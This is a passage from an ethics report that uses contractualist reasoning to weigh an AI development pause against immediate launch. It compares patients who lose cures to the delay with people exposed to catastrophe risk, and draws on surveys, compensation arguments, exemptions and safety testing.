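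Future people would have even weaker complaints against the pause. In this example, the cures arrive well before 2060 under either policy. If progress never caught up, people in 2060 would have the medicine of 2055, a small loss for most of them. Curran similarly thinks that bringing progress forward by five years would give each future person only a slight benefit.

Under limited aggregation, we may add up weaker complaints unless the other side's are much stronger. The patient's complaint is about 3.5 times as strong as the possible person's. If the cutoff is six times, we may add up the claims of everyone who might ever live, and together these would outweigh the complaints of any number of patients. A contractualist who accepts both limited aggregation and claims to existence therefore comes close to accepting the argument about 25 trillion lives. Someone who rejects claims to existence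 has to justify a pause to living people alone, and in this example the patient still has the strongest complaint.

### What living people want for their descendants

Living people, Häggström among them, also care about what happens after they die. A woman may want grandchildren, and a scientist may want others to finish her work. If everyone died, these hopes would fail, and each failure would be a personal loss to whoever held the hope.

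To see how much this might add to the case for a pause, let D be the number of years of life that a person would give up to ensure that humanity carries on. A pause that halves a 10% risk gives the young man 4 expected years of life, plus 5% of D. If the patient cares just as much about humanity's survival, the pause also reduces her loss by 5% of D. Their complaints are equal when

4 + 0.05D = 17.35 − 0.05D

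which gives a D of about 134 years. The table shows the figures for other levels of risk, assuming that the pause halves the risk and that the cures are certain if AI is safe.

| Risk now | D needed if both care | D needed if only the young man cares |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,934 years | 3,867 years |
| 10% | 134 years | 267 years |
| 20% | 34 years | 67 years |
| 25% | 14 years | 27 years |

At a 10% risk, the young man would have to value humanity's survival more than all 75 years he would live after a safe launch. Many parents would say they value their children that much. But living children have their own complaints against being killed, and counting their deaths again as losses to their parents would bring back the aggregation that contractualists reject. Hopes for grandchildren or for the future of one's work don't raise this problem, and at a 20% or 25% risk they might be enough to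 make the young man's complaint the stronger one.

However, these hopes have to be about his own life and projects. If he would give up thirty years because he thinks the universe should contain trillions of happy people, the personal-reasons restriction excludes his objection, just as it excludes the football viewer's objection on behalf of every other viewer.

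## Consent, compensation and exemptions

This report has so far compared the strength of people's complaints against two fixed policies. But a person with a strong complaint might drop it if she agreed to the policy or received compensation for her loss. A government could also change the policy to reduce her loss.

### If everyone had a veto

A surgeon needs a patient's informed consent, which means the patient must understand the operation and be free to refuse it. It seems natural to require the same of a company whose product might kill everyone. Häggström describes a difficulty that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson raised in 2006. If everyone a project affects may refuse it, one person can stop it, and a large engineering project affects so many people that somebody will always refuse. If a refusal doesn't stop the project, Hansson thinks "informed consent" is the wrong name for the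 procedure, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would have halted the technological progress that made the world rich, and that any weaker requirement would leave some people affected without their consent. He concludes that the medical idea of consent doesn't suit engineering projects that affect whole societies. The closest comparison he finds is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which nobody could opt out of either.

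With AI, a universal veto would also block both policies, because the healthy man would refuse to let development proceed and the woman would refuse the pause. One of the two has to happen, so the outcome would depend on which is the default. If developers need everyone's permission to proceed, the result is a permanent ban, and if governments need everyone's permission to stop them, there can be no pause. Neither the man nor the woman has any reason to accept the default the other would choose.

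Unlike patients, some governments have something close to a real veto over a pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would require "global coordination encompassing all relevant companies and governments". A single government with enough computing power could therefore wreck a pause by staying out of it.

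### Consent, presumed consent and votes

People give actual consent when they understand a policy and agree to it. Doctors treating an unconscious patient rely on hypothetical consent: they can't ask her, so they assume that she would agree if she could. A government can ask people what they think about AI, so it doesn't have the doctors' reason for relying on hypothetical consent.

Hypothetical consent also adds little to the ex ante comparison. In the earlier example of people who feel healthy but have a 5% chance of having only eight years left, the pause gives everyone 2.2 more expected years. Well-informed people who cared only about expected years would agree to it, but this only restates that the pause improves their prospects, and the patient who already has a diagnosis would still refuse. Scanlon's test also differs from consent, because someone can agree to a policy she could reasonably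 reject, as the woman with the cancer mutation who hopes for delays may be doing.

A vote doesn't need everyone to agree. Häggström wants elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and voters who are well informed about it, and he says we currently have neither. Suppose we had both, and 80% voted for a pause. The woman, who voted against it, could no longer complain that she had no say, but she would still die two years before her cure. Democracies usually ask the losers of a vote to accept the result partly because they may win the next one, but she won't be alive for it. If the majority votes to proceed, the man is in the same position, and the people who outvoted him can accept the risk only for themselves.

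People abroad have even less reason to accept the result. About 4% of the world's population lives in the United States. An American vote to proceed would endanger the other 96%, and a vote to pause might keep medicines from patients everywhere. Children can't vote in any country, and they have the most years to lose in a catastrophe. A treaty would bring in more governments, but many of them don't answer to voters.

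A vote is most useful when the two complaints are nearly equal. A fair vote would be a reasonable way to choose between the patient and the young man in the case where the patient's complaint was stronger by only 18 days, but it couldn't make up for a difference of 13 years.

### What people tell pollsters

In most polls, large majorities favour caution. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* surveyed 1,509 American adults in July and August 2025 about a pause, until stronger regulations are in place, on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks. The pause was favoured by 67% and opposed by 16%, with 17% unsure. The question mentioned that some experts had proposed the pause, but it didn't mention any drawbacks.

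*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reports a survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. Of those surveyed, 58% thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to.

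The survey suggests that old people don't want AI sooner, although Bostrom argued that they should, other things being equal. The 16% of adults who wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business or as fast as possible were younger than average. The 64% who wanted it never, or only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, were older than average.

Doubt about the medicine doesn't explain older Americans' caution. The table uses the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed about 1,300 adults in each of two rounds, on medical research in February and March and on regulation in June and July.

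| Age | Expect AI to be good for medical research | Expect it to be bad for medical research | Think government regulates AI too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 43% | 25% | 74% |
| 30–49 | 55% | 19% | 64% |
| 50–64 | 63% | 12% | 67% |
| 65 and over | 63% | 9% | 70% |

The oldest group is far more hopeful about medicine than the youngest, but almost as keen on regulation. But age is only a rough guide to who might be a delay victim, and neither organisation breaks its results down by health.

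Poll answers depend on the alternatives offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety standards beat every alternative, and most voters preferred safety measures to both an outright ban and no regulation. So some people who support a pause when it is the only proposal might prefer something milder. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters favoured careful development, which could mean almost any policy short of reckless haste, while two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

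Small changes in wording also affect poll results. In the informal American polls described in *my hobby running deranged surveys*, 6% of respondents thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea and 75% thought it was a bad one. Support doubled to 12% when the question was about AI that repeatedly improves itself, which many researchers see as the most likely route to superintelligence.

It is also unclear how firmly people hold these views. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

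### A trade that half of Australians refused

The most useful survey for this comparison asked 933 Australians to weigh the risk of an AI catastrophe against a delay in advanced AI (Noetel 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). Eighty percent would support a ten-year delay to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

On the worked example's assumptions, the ten-year delay would benefit most people. Someone with 40 years left would gain 2.75 expected years, while a patient with eight years left would lose 18.6. The 80% may therefore have answered in their own interest, and the patient could be among the other 20%.

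Noetel also reports that half of the Australians wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, someone with 40 years left who took the trade could expect

0.99 × (40 + 20) = 59.4 years

instead of 40. This matches Bostrom's modest case, where the break-even risk was 33%. The Australian figure gives some support to Häggström's guess that the average person would refuse a 1% risk even to live to 1,000, though it also means that about half of people didn't refuse a much smaller reward.

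Someone might turn this down because they don't believe the promise. A person who thought the extra 20 years had less than a 2% chance of arriving would be right to refuse. Others might refuse because they care about everyone else who would die, or about humanity's survival. If that were their only reason, they would have to value humanity's survival at more than 1,940 years of their own life, by the method used earlier for hopes about descendants. Others might reject any risk of extinction without weighing it against the benefits.

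A contractualist can learn from survey answers roughly how much people mind a risk or a delay, which helps in judging how serious each loss is. But a policy's popularity can't show that nobody could reasonably reject it. If 99% of people supported a pause that killed the other 1%, those who died would have the same complaint as if nobody had supported it. Answering a survey isn't consent either, because respondents don't give up any claim by answering.

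### Whose attitude to risk?

Two people with the same prospects can disagree about a gamble because one of them dislikes risk more. The calculations so far have mostly compared expected years of life, which ignores attitudes to risk. Suppose instead that a life has to be four times as long to be worth twice as much. We can then calculate the guaranteed lifespan each person would accept in place of each gamble.

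In the worked example, the young man values an immediate launch the same as 60.8 guaranteed years and the pause the same as 69.5, so the pause is worth 8.8 years to him instead of 4. The patient with eight years left values the launch the same as 22.7 guaranteed years and the pause the same as 7.8, so her loss from the pause falls from 17.35 years to 14.8. Her complaint is now 1.7 times as strong as his, down from more than four times.

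If a life has to be sixteen times as long to be worth twice as much, his complaint becomes the stronger one, at 18.7 years against 10.5. But even someone with such an extreme dislike of risk would accept a risk of up to 9.6% for 20 extra years, so that dislike can't explain why so many Australians refused 1%.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner should tolerate in return for faster economic growth. A planner has to choose one attitude to risk for everybody. Contractualists might prefer to use each person's own attitude, but a pairwise comparison gives priority to the strongest complaint. Using individual attitudes would therefore bring back Hansson's veto problem, because the most frightened person could stop AI and the person most desperate for a cure could stop a pause.

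Scanlon's version of contractualism can avoid this problem because it relies on the reasons people in a given position normally have, rather than one person's feelings, so a normal dislike of risk would count but a phobia wouldn't. This seems right, but normal attitudes to risk still vary, and the results above show that people's complaints can change a good deal within the normal range.

### Paying the victims

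If agreement is out of reach, compensation might partly replace it. Yunmeng Cai has proposed that nobody may impose a risk without guaranteeing the eventual victims enough compensation to reduce their harm to a reasonable level. Richard Endörfer thinks some such principle is correct, but he argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (*Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, 2025) that ex ante contractualists can't support it.

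His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies. Ten million people like him live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of serious injury from falling aircraft parts. A piece of debris hits Jeb and he loses an arm. Suppose that $500,000 would fully make up for this. The airlines could promise that sum to anyone they injure, or they could pay everyone under the flight paths the same amount discounted for the risk, which is

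$500,000 × 1/1,000,000 = $0.50

and give the injured nothing more. Before the accident, both schemes are worth 50 cents to Jeb. If the airlines raised the advance payment to a dollar, a Jeb who cared only about expected money would prefer it. An ex ante contractualist then has to tell a man who has just lost his arm that the dollar settled the matter. Endörfer calls this callous.

Cai argues that guaranteed compensation also relieves people's fear of becoming uncompensated victims. Endörfer replies that the fear of such a small risk is also small, so the airlines could cover it by slightly increasing the advance payment. He gives a similar reply about risk-averse people, who would prefer a large enough sure payment, perhaps $10,000, to the promise of $500,000 after an injury.

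Ex ante contractualists could also say that everyone has a duty to help Jeb once he is hurt. Endörfer thinks this gives them a dilemma. If the duty covers only emergency care, Jeb is still much worse off than he could easily have been. If it is as generous as full compensation, contractualists who use the ex post measure can permit air travel as well, and the ex ante measure loses its main advantage of forbidding less.

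The second half of this dilemma isn't very damaging, because it removes one argument for the ex ante measure without showing that someone who uses that measure must abandon Jeb. Frick's decomposition test may help here. Refusing to help an injured man is a separate act, and the people who refuse have to justify it to him when his prospects are already bad. Endörfer's objection does work against anyone who thinks that a fair gamble settles everything in advance.

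Nobody could be compensated after an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, because the victims, their relatives, the company and its insurer would all be gone. Anyone who wants to compensate people for the risk therefore has to pay them beforehand. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, compensation for an extra 5% risk of death would be $650,000 per person, before subtracting any benefits the person gets from AI. For the 340 million people in the United States alone, the total would be about $221 trillion, or about seven years of the country's output.

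Endörfer gives a reason why paying might not be enough, even if a company could afford it. No amount of compensation makes it permissible to fire a revolver at someone's legs, because the victim can object to the treatment itself. The man might object to a launch in the same way.

Governments can help victims of the delay only while they are alive. They could pay for nursing, pain relief and time off work, and support the families afterwards. They would have to do this when people fell ill, not at the start of the pause, when most future victims feel healthy. At that stage, by the ex ante measure, a healthy woman would owe the government thanks because the pause improves her prospects. If she fell ill in the third year and officials told her she owed them thanks, they would be treating her the way the airlines treated Jeb. Money could make her last two years easier without making up for the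 twenty more that the cure would have given her.

### A pause that costs patients less

A fixed end date protects patients from a pause that lasts decades, but it does less for a patient whose date of death is certain. Someone who will die in exactly six years misses a cure that would have arrived in five without a pause, whether the pause lasts two years or ten.

Shortening a pause helps people whose prognosis is uncertain. With a five-year pause, a patient who has ten years left on average and the same risk of dying every year has a 24% chance of dying in the gap between the earlier cure and the later one. The chance falls to 11% with a two-year pause and 6% with a one-year pause. Her ex ante complaint shrinks too, but ex post, each person who dies in the gap loses as much as before.

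An exemption for medical AI can shrink the loss itself. Let e be the chance that exempt systems produce the patient's cure just as early as an immediate launch would have. In the worked example, her complaint against the pause falls to

17.35 − 19e years

The earlier rough guess was that 40% of the expected health gains don't need AI more advanced than a capable assistant. If e is 0.4, she still loses 9.75 years, more than twice what the young man gains. Her complaint falls to the level of his only when e reaches about 0.7. The exemption also has to be safe, because the young man loses 0.7 expected years for every percentage point of risk that exempt systems let back in.

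Faster trials would save many people, but they mostly change who has the complaint against the pause. Suppose regulators cut the time from launch to cure from five years to two. After a five-year pause, the cures would arrive in year seven, in time for the patient with eight years left. She would be better off than under an immediate launch with slow trials. However, the government could speed up trials without pausing AI, and then the cures would arrive in year two. Compared with that policy, somebody with six years left would lose about 17.5 years under the pause.

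The same goes for extra money for medical research, which a government could spend under either policy. But only a pause would idle the computers that companies had bought to train general models. A treaty could put some of these to work on biology, with inspectors to check what they were running. Patients would then get something in return for the delay that they couldn't otherwise have had. Its value would depend on what narrow tools can do.

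### Proceeding with less danger to bystanders

According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable in the nuclear, aviation, food and drug industries, and companies must show that they meet the standard. AI companies could face the same rule, and outside testers' results could stop a launch.

Suppose the government permanently blocks any system that fails a test, and the test catches half of all dangerous systems and passes every safe one. The table adds this policy and a pause with a medical exemption (e = 0.4) to the worked example.

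| Policy | Young man's expected years | Patient's expected years |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 67.5 | 25.2 |
| Launch now if the system passes the test | 70.25 | 25.6 |
| Five-year pause | 71.5 | 7.85 |
| Five-year pause with medical exemption | 71.5 | 15.45 |

The test reduces the young man's complaint against launching from 4 years to 1.25 and leaves the patient slightly better off. No other option considered here helps one of them so much while harming the other so little. If the test wrongly blocked one safe system in ten, the patient would lose 1.8 years, still far less than she would lose under a pause.

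The weakest assumption is that the test catches half of the dangerous systems, and Häggström would dispute it. If the test caught only one in ten, the young man's complaint would stay at about 3.5 years. Delaying AI to develop better tests might be worthwhile, but then the patient would have to wait again.

Liability would make developers pay for harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts judged that users and the public were most vulnerable, and that developers and governments bore most of the responsibility. The study recommends liability and mandatory insurance, among other measures, to shift costs off the public.

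Holding companies liable for the harm they cause makes sense for disasters that courts would survive. It does little to deter a company from risking extinction, because the company wouldn't expect to be sued afterwards and can't lose more than it owns. Fines for dangerous conduct that hurt nobody would work better, because they could be collected before a catastrophe. Insurers could also refuse to cover a launch they thought was reckless.

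Sharing the benefits answers the young man's objection that others profit from a danger he bears, but it slightly strengthens his case for waiting. Suppose he is poor and would never get the cures. A launch then gives him 49.5 expected years and a permanent ban gives him 55, so he has a complaint against launching. If the company guarantees him treatment, a launch gives him 67.5 years and he should prefer it to the ban. But he should still prefer a pause to launching now. The pause adds 3 expected years without the guarantee and 4 with it, because the guarantee gives him a longer life to protect and he would still get the treatment after the pause.

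### What remains of each complaint

In the worked example, the young man still faces a 5% risk of death after the test, as he would after the pause, and he can't opt out. If the catastrophe happens, nobody will be able to apologise to him or look after his family. Better testing could reduce the risk, but a developer can't show that the risk is zero when launching a system more capable than any before it.

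The patient still has a complaint if her cure needs the systems that the pause is meant to hold back. Exempting those systems would end the pause, but without them she will die of a disease that they might have cured.
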